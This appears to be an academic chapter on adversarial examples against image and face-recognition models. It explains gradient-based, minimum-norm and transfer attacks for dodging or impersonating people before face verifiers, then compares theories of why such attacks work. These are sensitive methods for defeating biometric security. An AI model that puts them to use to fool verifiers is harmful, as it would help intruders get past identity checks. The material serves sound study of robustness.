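Keeping only the sign of each gradient entry suits an $L_\infty$ budget, which limits each pixel separately. In the three-pixel image, with a budget of 4, the signed step is the (4, −4, 4) that raised the score by 0.14. Changing any pixel by less would reduce that gain without allowing a larger change to another pixel. An $L_2$ budget is shared between the pixels, so the best step is proportional to the gradient, with the largest changes in the pixels that most affect the score.

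If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the signed step is the best perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on logistic regression, which is such a model, trained to tell handwritten threes from sevens. A budget of a quarter of the brightness range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the calculation is only approximate because the score doesn't change linearly between the original image and the altered one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear along the signed-gradient direction than along random ones.

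### Repeated steps within a budget

The obvious remedy is to take a short step, recalculate the gradient at the new point and step again:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_k+\eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla L_y(x_k))\big)$$

The step size is $\eta$, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a pixel starts at 100, with a budget of 4 and steps of 3. The first step takes it to 103. The second would take it to 106, so the projection sets it to 104. If the pixel's gradient has the opposite sign at the new image, the next step takes it back to 101. For impersonation, the plus again becomes a minus and $L_y$ becomes $L_t$. With embeddings, the search follows the gradient of the similarity instead.

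Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this procedure, projected gradient descent, as a general way to search for the highest loss within a budget. The search could easily get stuck on a minor peak, so they restarted it from random points around each image, as many as 100,000 times for some images. The searches ended at widely separated perturbations, typically almost at right angles to one another, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better, though they allowed that there might be an isolated higher peak that none of these searches would find. They used handwritten digits and small photographs of objects rather than faces, but their result suggests that an attacker usually has many different perturbations available for the same image.

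### Why dodging can need a random start

Suppose Ana wants to dodge a verifier and starts from the photograph that the system used to make her template. The similarity is 1, the highest possible value. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at such a maximum, so the signed step adds zero to every pixel, and repeating it changes nothing.

The formula for the squared distance shows the same thing. Write $e(x)$ for the embedding of the image, $e_a$ for Ana's template, and $J$ for the table of rates at which each number in the embedding responds to each pixel. With the template held fixed,

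$$\nabla\|e(x)-e_a\|^2=2J^\top\big(e(x)-e_a\big)$$

When the image is the enrolled photograph, the bracket is zero and so is the gradient. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) points out that a search that only follows the gradient stops wherever the gradient is zero, even if the point isn't a maximum. In Ana's case, the search would stop where the distance she wants to increase is at its minimum.

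A small random change to the pixels solves the problem by moving the embedding slightly off the template. The gradient there is small but points away from the template, and its size doesn't matter because the signed step uses only the sign of each component.

Impersonation from the same photograph doesn't usually have this problem. In the plane used earlier, Ben's template is at a right angle to Ana's. Rotating her embedding by $\theta$ towards his gives it a similarity of $\cos\theta$ to her template and $\sin\theta$ to his. At $\theta=0$, the similarity to her template has a slope of zero, while the similarity to his is at its steepest.

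Dodging also avoids this problem if Ana starts from a different photograph of herself, because at a similarity of 0.80 to her template, the slope is already 60% of its maximum. Yang and colleagues used pairs of photographs of the same person and found that the repeated search performed about equally well with and without random starts.

### The smallest perturbation that works

A search within a fixed budget shows whether an attack can succeed at that size. It gives no reason to stop early, so the final perturbation may be larger than necessary. A minimum-norm search instead looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. It can't simply follow the gradient of the decision, because a label stays the same until it suddenly switches. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* replaces the label with a quantity that changes gradually, and minimises

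$$\|r\|+c\,g(x+r),\qquad g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}s_i(x')-s_t(x'),\,0\Big)$$

The function $g$ measures how far the target's score is below the highest score among the other people, and is zero if the target's score is at least as high. If the scores are 5 for Ana, 4 for Ben and 1 for Chloe, then $g$ is 1 for an attack targeted at Ben and 4 for one targeted at Chloe. The constant $c$ sets the weight of $g$ relative to the size of the perturbation. The search tries several values of $c$, because if $c$ is too small, the minimum is the unchanged image, and if it is very large, the perturbation's size hardly affects where the minimum is.

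A targeted method also works for the untargeted goal, since the attacker can run it for every wrong person and keep the smallest perturbation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate alternative to this. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses targeted runs to guide an untargeted search, and accepts any wrong answer found along the way. An experiment can therefore use a targeted objective and still measure untargeted success.

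Verifiers have no class scores to put into $g$, so Yang and colleagues wrote a new objective for them. To measure how large a perturbation each face needed, they also ran fixed-budget searches at different values of $\varepsilon$, repeatedly narrowing the range between a budget that failed and one that succeeded.

Whatever the method, the perturbation it finds is only an upper limit on the true minimum.

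### A worked example with three people

For linear scores, the minimum has an exact formula. Let each person's score be $s_i(x)=w_i\cdot x+b_i$, where $w_i$ is a list of weights, one for each pixel, and $b_i$ is a constant. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, divide the gap between two scores by the length of the difference between their weights. The result is the $L_2$ distance from the image to the boundary where the two people tie:

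$$d_{ij}=\frac{|s_i-s_j|}{\|w_i-w_j\|_2}$$

Ana's photograph again scores 5 for Ana, 4 for Ben and 1 for Chloe, and the difference between any two people's weights has length 2. The photograph is therefore (5 − 4)/2 = 0.5 from the Ana–Ben boundary and (5 − 1)/2 = 2 from the Ana–Chloe boundary. An untargeted attack needs a perturbation just over 0.5, while an attack targeted at Chloe needs at least 2.

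"At least" matters because Chloe's score has to beat Ben's as well as Ana's. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the three lists of weights also add up to zero. If Ana's image moves straight towards the Ana–Chloe boundary, each unit of distance lowers Ana's score by one point, raises Chloe's by one and leaves Ben's unchanged.

| Distance moved | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
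| 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Ana |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | tie between Ana and Ben |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Ben |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | tie between Ben and Chloe |

At a distance of 2, Chloe's score has caught up with Ana's, but the system returns Ben. Chloe wins on this route only after a distance of 3. A better route also lowers Ben's score, and reaches a three-way tie at 3.33 points each after a distance of about 2.08. Any further movement in Chloe's favour makes the system return Chloe. Sharif and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for the impersonations that failed against a network trained on 2,622 people. Other people's regions may lie between the attacker and the target, so the attacker has to cross several boundaries.

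The gradient of the softmax loss also depends on the goal. In the example, the system gives Ana a probability of 0.72, Ben 0.27 and Chloe 0.01. Raising the loss on Ana moves the image in the direction

$$0.27\,(w_B-w_A)+0.01\,(w_C-w_A)$$

This direction points almost entirely towards Ben, although the attacker hasn't chosen him as a target. Lowering the loss on Chloe gives the direction $0.72\,(w_C-w_A)+0.27\,(w_C-w_B)$, which raises Chloe's score relative to both of the others.

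Real networks aren't linear, so DeepFool approximates the network as linear near the current image, moves to the nearest boundary this approximation predicts, and repeats the calculation until the label changes. It isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible perturbation, but its perturbations were on average about a fifth as large as those from the single signed step, which was designed for speed and for a different norm.

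Some targets are also farther away than others in real networks, though the relative difference is smaller than in the example, where Chloe is about four times as far away as Ben. For ten classes of handwritten digits, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* found average $L_2$ distances of 1.36 for the easiest target, 1.76 for a random one and 2.60 for the hardest. For ten classes of small colour photographs, the average distances were 0.17, 0.33 and 0.51.

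### Why perturbations transfer

All these searches need the model's gradient, so a black-box attacker may have to run them on another model. Whether the perturbation transfers depends partly on how the two models' gradients line up. Let $\psi$ be the angle between them. A short step of $L_2$ length $\varepsilon$ along the first model's gradient changes the second model's loss, $L'$, by about

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla L'(x)\|\cos\psi$$

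When the two models' gradients are 60° apart, a step along the first model's gradient has half the effect on the second model that a step along its own gradient would have. At 90° the step has almost no effect, and beyond that it weakens the attack. Models trained on similar data for the same task often rely on similar patterns, so their gradients are somewhat similar. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) notes that earlier studies linked transfer to this similarity and to the smoothness of the models.

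A perturbation can also fit its source model too closely. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 photographs using ResNet-50 and tested them on other networks, counting any wrong answer as a success. These networks included VGG-16, which belongs to the same broad family of convolutional networks as ResNet-50, and ViT, a vision transformer with a different design.

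| Search on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signed step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten smaller steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |

The repeated search worked far better against ResNet-50, the model it used, but worse against the other two. A likely reason is that the later steps exploit details of ResNet-50 that the other networks don't share.

Theory supports this. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) derives an upper limit on the attacker's loss on an unseen model, where a lower loss means a better attack. The limit is the sum of her loss on the source model, a term for how sharply that loss changes nearby, and the largest difference between the two models' losses around the image. A perturbation that works only at one exact point may fail on a slightly different model, which may not have the same weak spot. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved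 Adversarial Transferability* (2025) also derives a limit that depends on the discrepancy between the models. An attacker can't calculate that discrepancy for a model she can't inspect, so these results are more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. Tong, Chen and colleagues state in *FACESEC* that there is no theoretical guarantee that a perturbation will transfer.

It is less clear which similarities between models help a perturbation transfer. For face recognition, Tong and colleagues found that knowing the target's architecture helped an attacker significantly more than knowing its training data, and Yang and colleagues found good transfer between models with similar architectures. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that one attack transferred best between detectors with the same underlying network, while another depended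 more on shared pretraining and training data. Averaged over source models, the two attacks succeeded only 7.21% and 19.52% of the time. Both came close to complete success when the experimenters counted an image as vulnerable if a perturbation from any other source model worked. A low average therefore doesn't make a detector safe, although an attacker wouldn't know in advance which source model to use.

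### Why a chosen answer transfers less well

Suppose an altered photograph of Ana scores 3.0 for Ana, 3.2 for Ben and 3.4 for Chloe on the source model, so the attack targeted at Chloe succeeds. An unseen model with slightly different weights gives 3.1, 3.5 and 3.3, and returns Ben. The attack still causes an error on the unseen model, but not the one the attacker chose. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) states formally that a targeted attack transfers only if the target's score on the unseen model is higher than that of every other class. An error transfers if anyone else scores higher than the true person.

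*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that a large perturbation may also confuse an unseen model simply by distorting the image, which inflates untargeted transfer rates. General distortion is much less likely to produce one particular label. The paper reports that most attacks had a targeted transfer rate of nearly 0% at a budget of 4/255.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that untargeted examples transferred easily between models, while targeted examples made with existing methods almost never kept their target label. When they calculated each perturbation on several models together, a large proportion of targeted examples kept the label. A perturbation that has to work on several models can't rely on the quirks of one, so it may look more like the target. *Concept-based Adversarial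 Attack* (2025) observes that methods built for transfer often produce clear visual features of the target class.

Reported transfer rates aren't always comparable. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) counts transfer only among the examples that fool the source model. If 50 of 100 altered images fool the source model and 20 of those 50 also fool the unseen model, the transfer rate by this definition is 40%, though only 20% of all the altered images fool both models.

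The argument about rival classes doesn't apply to verifiers, because no third person can outscore the victim. In experiments on faces, dodging has transferred better in some cases and impersonation in others. In *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025), a standard repeated search on one face network achieved dodging rates of 40.40%, 44.23% and 31.27% on three others, and impersonation rates of 37.97%, 70.47% and 42.57%. Impersonation transferred better to the last two. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) tested near-infrared systems that assign a probability to each identity, so the victim does have rivals. An earlier transfer attack averaged 37.61% for dodging and 19.30% for impersonation on these systems.

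## Why can a small change alter the decision?

One brightness step is the smallest change an ordinary digital image can store. But an image contains so many values that an attacker who changes each by one step in a well-chosen direction can shift the score a long way. This cumulative effect explains how tiny perturbations defeat simple models. Researchers still disagree about why training gives neural networks the same weakness.

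### Many small changes add up

Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$, with each value between 0 and 1. The best perturbation within an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ is then the signed step, which can raise the score by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' sizes, ignoring their signs.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Let every weight be either 0.001 or −0.001, and let $\varepsilon$ be 1/255, or one brightness step. Changing one value by $\varepsilon$ shifts the score by about 0.000004, but changing every value in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 150,528 × 0.001/255, or about 0.59. If any score above zero counts as a yes, the attacker can take an image from a score of 0.30 to −0.29 and reverse the answer.

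If she instead chooses the direction of each change by coin toss, most of the changes cancel out. The average shift is zero and the standard deviation is $0.001/255\times\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.0015. For an image with $n$ values, the aligned change is $\sqrt n$ times this standard deviation, which is 388 times here and 194 times for the 37,632 values of an aligned colour face.

Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for an attack, even when training a network to resist one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits while randomly adding or subtracting the maximum allowed change at each pixel. It still misread 86.2% of the images altered by their signed step, compared with 89.4% for a network of the same kind trained without the noise.

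The change needed to reverse a linear classifier's decision depends on the score and the weights, not on the number of pixels alone. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), the perturbation that exactly reverses the score changes each value by $2|w\cdot x|/\|w\|_1$, which is small only when the original score is small compared with the sum of the weights' sizes. Suppose each pixel is copied into a block of four, and each copy gets a quarter of the original weight. The score and the sum of the weights' sizes stay the same, so the attacker must still change each value by the same amount. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) lists a worsening effect in higher dimensions as a prediction of the linear account, but that prediction holds only if the weights don't shrink enough to compensate.

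Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks have the same weakness because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this as the generally accepted explanation.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

In a nonlinear network, the gradient takes the place of the weights, and the calculation holds only near the original image. A network could have a gradient close to zero around every photograph and still change its answer sharply between photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a large enough network can represent such a function, whereas a linear model can't. The calculation doesn't explain why ordinary training fails to find such a function.

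Linearity also does not fully explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. In the linear account, separately trained networks all approach the same best linear classifier and so share its weaknesses. But networks are less linear than usual in the direction of the signed step.

### Ordinary errors in many dimensions

Every trained model makes some mistakes. In a space with many dimensions, even very rare mistakes can be close to almost every correct input.

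Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated this with an artificial task. A network receives a point in 500 dimensions and decides whether it lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Suppose it misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, if they all sit in one round cap at a pole. But in 500 dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface is close to the equator, so a cap that covers 1% of the surface has to reach almost that far, and most points are near its edge. For an error rate $\mu$ in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

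$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability $\mu$. For 1% it is 2.33.

| Error rate | Limit in 500 dimensions | Limit in 50,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.057 | 0.006 |
| 1% | 0.104 | 0.010 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.166 | 0.017 |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 | 0.021 |

Making errors ten thousand times rarer, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance.

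Gilmer and colleagues then trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. By searching along the inner sphere, they still found errors an average of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network, whose mathematical form suited the task, avoided these errors and learned a perfect boundary with the same training. With only a million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of the 500 coefficients that set its boundary were outside the correct range. For a typical point the faulty coefficients cancelled out, but an attacker can look for a point where they don't. Even when the experimenters started this network from a perfect boundary, further training introduced errors, because it reduced the average loss while making the worst case worse.

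*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also describes a classifier for the two spheres that remains almost perfect under attack. Copying the label of the nearest training point doesn't work, because two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, while a random point on the outer sphere is only about 1.64 from a random point on the inner one. The geometry of this task makes small errors serious, but whether they occur depends on the model and its training.

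### From noise to adversarial examples

Real photographs don't lie on a sphere. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, therefore looked at the random noise around each image. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the error rate in noise determines the $L_2$ distance to it:

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value, and $\mu$ is the share of noisy copies that the model misclassifies. Their example uses an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Each image has 3,072 values, so noise with $\sigma=0.1$ moves it by about 5.54 in total. If the model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, the nearest error is only about 0.23 away, roughly 1/24 of that distance.

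They compared this prediction with the nearest errors that a repeated gradient search found on several networks. For most test images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the distance to the nearest error was close to the prediction. The difference was largest for a network trained on attacked images (adversarial training), whose errors were farther away than predicted. These results suggest that ordinary networks have adversarial examples at about the distance predicted from their mistakes in noise.

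The distance to an error can also depend heavily on the attacker's goal. For one photograph of a panda, the flat-boundary formula estimated the distance to the nearest "miniature poodle" error as 0.246, and a targeted search found one at 0.189. An untargeted search found a different wrong answer, "indri" (a kind of lemur), at only 0.024. The error rate for one wrong answer is therefore a poor guide to how close the others are.

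The strict version of the geometric argument, that a given error rate forces errors to be close, fails on real data. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for handwritten digits that covered 1% of the data but was 6.59 away on average. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors 1.3 away on average, so a network with the same accuracy could in principle be far more robust. The formula for noise avoids this objection by using errors on noisy images rather than clean ones, but it doesn't explain why a network makes those errors.

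*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) raises another objection. In a controlled visual task with almost unlimited training data, ordinary test errors were mostly close to the true boundary between classes, where people would also struggle. Adversarial errors appeared almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. They fell by 90% when the attacker could use only images that the task might produce. Most adversarial errors were therefore on images that the training data did not cover, unlike the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found on their spheres. Training with random noise reduced adversarial errors by a similar amount, which fits the link that Ford and colleagues found.

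*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) adds that this kind of geometric argument explains why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why a single gradient step finds them so easily. A misclassified input can be very close to the original and still be hard to find among thousands of directions. Approximate linearity better explains why the search is easy, so a full explanation may need both ideas.

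### Patterns that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers another explanation. It argues that photographs contain faint patterns that genuinely predict the right answer, even though people don't notice or use them. In training, a network learns to use any pattern that helps, and an attacker can then reverse the faint ones with a small change.

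Their definition begins with a feature, which is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. For two classes with labels $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+r)\Big]>0$$

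Suppose a model has to tell Ana (1) from Ben (−1), and can use two patterns. The figures are invented.

| Pattern | Average agreement with the label | Most the attacker can subtract | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad shape of the jaw | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Faint texture of the skin | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.6 |

Ordinary training leads a model to rely more on the skin texture because texture predicts the label better. An attacker can alter that texture so that the model mistakes Ana for Ben. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features.

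To test the idea, the researchers chose a new label at random for each training image. They added a small perturbation that made an existing network give the new label, then saved the image with that label. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They trained a fresh network on these apparently mislabelled pictures, and it classified unaltered, correctly labelled test photographs with good accuracy.

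Because the experimenters had chosen the labels at random, the visible contents of the pictures barely helped the new network. It must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to real photographs. In a stricter version, they relabeled each class as one fixed other class, such as all dogs as cats. A network that learned the visible shapes would then consistently mislabel real photographs, yet the trained network still classified them with useful accuracy. An adversarial perturbation can therefore carry real information about the target class, which would be surprising if it only exploited random flaws in one network.

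The explanation also accounts for transfer, provided that separately trained networks pick up the same faint patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment. They rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the patterns used by an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on these images produced a network with some resistance to attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and found much less resistance than in an adversarially trained network. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy under attack was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. They argue that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features. If they are right, the result doesn't count against the theory, but the experiment didn't separate the two kinds of pattern as cleanly as intended.

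### Weak spots in a single network

Crawford and colleagues mainly object that some adversarial examples don't use predictive patterns. They call these adversarial bugs, meaning weak spots specific to one set of trained weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes and mentioned an earlier demonstration of adversarial examples that don't rely on non-robust features.

To measure the difference, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each network from different random starting weights. If a perturbation also changed the copies' answers substantially, they treated it as using patterns in the data. If it fooled the original network but barely changed the copies' outputs, they counted it as a bug. They tried this on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

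When only small changes were allowed, a sizeable share of the successful attacks exploited bugs in the model. Once the limit rose past a certain point, most used predictive patterns in the data. This suggests that exploiting a bug often takes less change than reversing a predictive pattern, which may partly explain why very small perturbations transfer poorly.

Sorting attacks by whether they transfer is partly circular, since a pattern that only one copy had learned would count as a bug. In a separate test, the experimenters flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recoloured altered images, as they had done with the training images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples made not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the correct label. An earlier experiment, which Crawford and colleagues repeated, also showed that a fresh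 network learns nothing useful about ordinary photographs from relabelled non-transferring examples. The two kinds of adversarial example therefore seem to behave differently, although Crawford and colleagues suspect that they are ends of a continuous range.

### Features that share dimensions

While the theory of non-robust features concerns the data, a newer group of explanations concerns how a network stores what it has learned. A layer with 500 numbers has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but a network may need to represent thousands of features. It can fit them in by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This overlap causes interference, because activating one feature also slightly activates the features that overlap with it.

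On ordinary inputs only a few features are active, so interference stays low. An attacker can activate many at once, and their small effects add up as they do with pixels. Suppose 1,000 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.03. If the attacker raises each of them by 0.02, the target rises by 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.6.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small artificial networks that had to compress 100 input features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such a network packs in more features, which increases superposition, when each feature is active less often. They trained 30 networks with different levels of feature activity and measured how much an attack increased the reconstruction error. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, with one dip where the networks had arranged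 features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so changing either vulnerability or superposition affected the other.

Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a full-sized network, or adjust it at will. Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. The autoencoder reconstructed activity more accurately for networks that resisted attacks better, which they interpreted as a sign of less superposition. However, its accuracy would also improve if a network's features had become easier to predict from one another.

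Ordinary images activated an average of 126 features in the last stage of the network. Images altered by a repeated search activated 351, which is consistent with the theory, but images altered by a single signed step activated 128, almost no increase. If single-step attacks also work mainly through interference, this count doesn't show it.

### Predicting an attack from interference

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, asked whether the arrangement of features predicts which perturbation an attacker will find. Their artificial network squeezes its input into a few numbers and then scores each class by how well those numbers match the class's direction. To turn class $j$ into class $k$, the best perturbation under an $L_2$ budget points along

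$$W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)$$

Here $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions of the two classes, and $W_e$ is the weight matrix that turns the input into the compressed numbers.

Perturbations found by gradient search closely matched the prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the artificial network is linear and the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores. A gradient search would therefore point in roughly that direction whatever explanation researchers gave.

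In the experiment without compression, the network had as many dimensions as classes, and it represented each class with its own direction, at a right angle to the others. The experimenters found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

They also varied how features occurred together in the training data. When features occurred independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred together in a strong pattern, the pattern led every network to nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Even the networks with a 5% transfer rate had learned the same task from the same kind of data, so in this toy task transfer depended on how each network stored the features as well as on the data.

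Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers that classify images. They measured how strongly an attack pushed each class's score and compared the results with the pattern expected from interference. They left out the original and target classes, which would have agreed almost automatically. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when they squeezed the image representation into two numbers, but only 0.16 when they allowed ten. The two-number network classified 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-number network.

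Compression can occur without a deliberately narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference thus seems to shape attacks strongly under heavy compression and much less otherwise. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary, a more cautious claim than Gorton and Lewis's suggestion that it might be the primary cause.

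In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect this account to the one about non-robust features. He gave an artificial network 30 strong features, scaled by 6.0, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2. With adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features, so it had fewer features to pack into the same space.

The link is plausible, but the design made this result likely. With the paper's settings, the attack budget is roughly 1.0 to 1.4, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attack could therefore overwhelm any weak feature, so the network would gain little from keeping it. Real photographs might not divide so neatly into strong and weak patterns.

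### The number of dimensions a class occupies

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the images a network would confidently assign to a class spread across far more dimensions than the images a person would recognise as that class. The network's set includes images that no camera would ever take. If its set of "cat" images extends in almost every direction, nearly any picture will be close to some part of it.

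They sampled the set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was at least 90% confident of the class. To estimate the number of dimensions, they used the participation ratio, which counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$, then

$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Four directions with variances of 1, 1, 1 and 0 give 9/3 = 3 dimensions. Variances of 10, 1, 1 and 0 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because one direction accounts for most of the spread.

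For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural photographs of one class spread over about 10. For an ImageNet network, the samples spread over more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and natural photographs of one class over about 20.

In a simplified mathematical model, the squared distance from a random image to such a set fell from about 500 when the set had few dimensions to about 50 when it filled the space. A squared distance of 50 is an $L_2$ distance of about 7, whereas the $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 that the experimenters used to judge robustness allows an $L_2$ distance of at most 1.7 in 3,072 dimensions. The model therefore shows that a set with more dimensions lies closer to the image, but not that it lies close enough for an attack.

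Salvatore and colleagues then examined 18 networks with different levels of robustness. As they had predicted, the more robust networks had class sets with fewer dimensions, and those sets were farther from random noise. Even in the most robust networks, the sets had about 250 dimensions, compared with 10 for natural images. In those networks, some samples from the classes with the fewest dimensions looked to people like the right animal, but most other samples looked like noise.

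The agreement between the two predictions may partly result from the method, because every sample starts as noise. If the network becomes confident after only a small change, the finished samples will still be spread out almost like noise and have a high participation ratio. A high dimension and a short distance from noise could then be two measurements of the same thing.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because it counts all the unnatural images that a network accepts but only natural photographs for people. People can still recognise a cat after a slight change to any of the 3,072 values, so the full set of images they would accept also extends in every direction. A fairer comparison would ask people to judge images that also started as noise. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the number of dimensions, so the correlation doesn't show that reducing it would make a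 network robust.

### Which explanations are compatible?

Several of these explanations cover different parts of the problem and can be true together. Accumulation describes how a small change in the input becomes a large change in the score. Non-robust features explain why the network is sensitive in directions that carry information about the classes, and interference describes how it stores that information. A network could learn faint but useful patterns, store them in overlapping directions and, as a result, accept a vast range of strange images as one class. Its errors in noise would then be another effect of the same causes.

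Researchers disagree about the causes and how much each contributes. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's robustness by the data and the attacker's budget. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction interferes with those of other features. Experimenters could test this by keeping the training data fixed and giving the network more capacity. If vulnerability fell sharply, interference would be a major cause. If it hardly changed while the network kept using the same faint patterns, the data would be the better explanation.

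Adversarial bugs and non-robust features also imply different outcomes for new networks. If a perturbation reverses a non-robust feature, a pattern in the data, it should often transfer, and a new network trained on the perturbed examples should learn something useful. Neither should happen if the perturbation exploits a bug, a weak spot in the original network. Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that both kinds exist, in proportions that depend on the perturbation budget. An experiment at only one budget could therefore make either explanation look complete.

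### Have researchers tested these explanations on faces or voices?

None of these papers reports a test on a face-recognition or speaker-recognition model. The closest is an experiment by Salvatore and colleagues on CLIP, a model that places images and written descriptions in a shared embedding space. Their test accepted an image if its cosine similarity to a description was above a threshold, much as a verifier does. The accepted images spread over more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, even when the "description" was a string of meaningless letters. But the threshold was 0.6, while natural images typically score about 0.3 against simple descriptions, so a biometric verifier with a comparably strict threshold would reject nearly everyone.

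| Explanation | Tested on | Result on faces that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in noise (Ford and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Error rates in noise don't predict how large a perturbation an attack needs |
| Non-robust features (Ilyas and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet | A fresh network learns nothing about real faces from relabelled, altered ones |
| Interference (Gorton and Lewis; Stevinson and colleagues) | Artificial networks, small-image classifiers and, indirectly, an ImageNet network | A larger embedding reduces overlap between features but not vulnerability |
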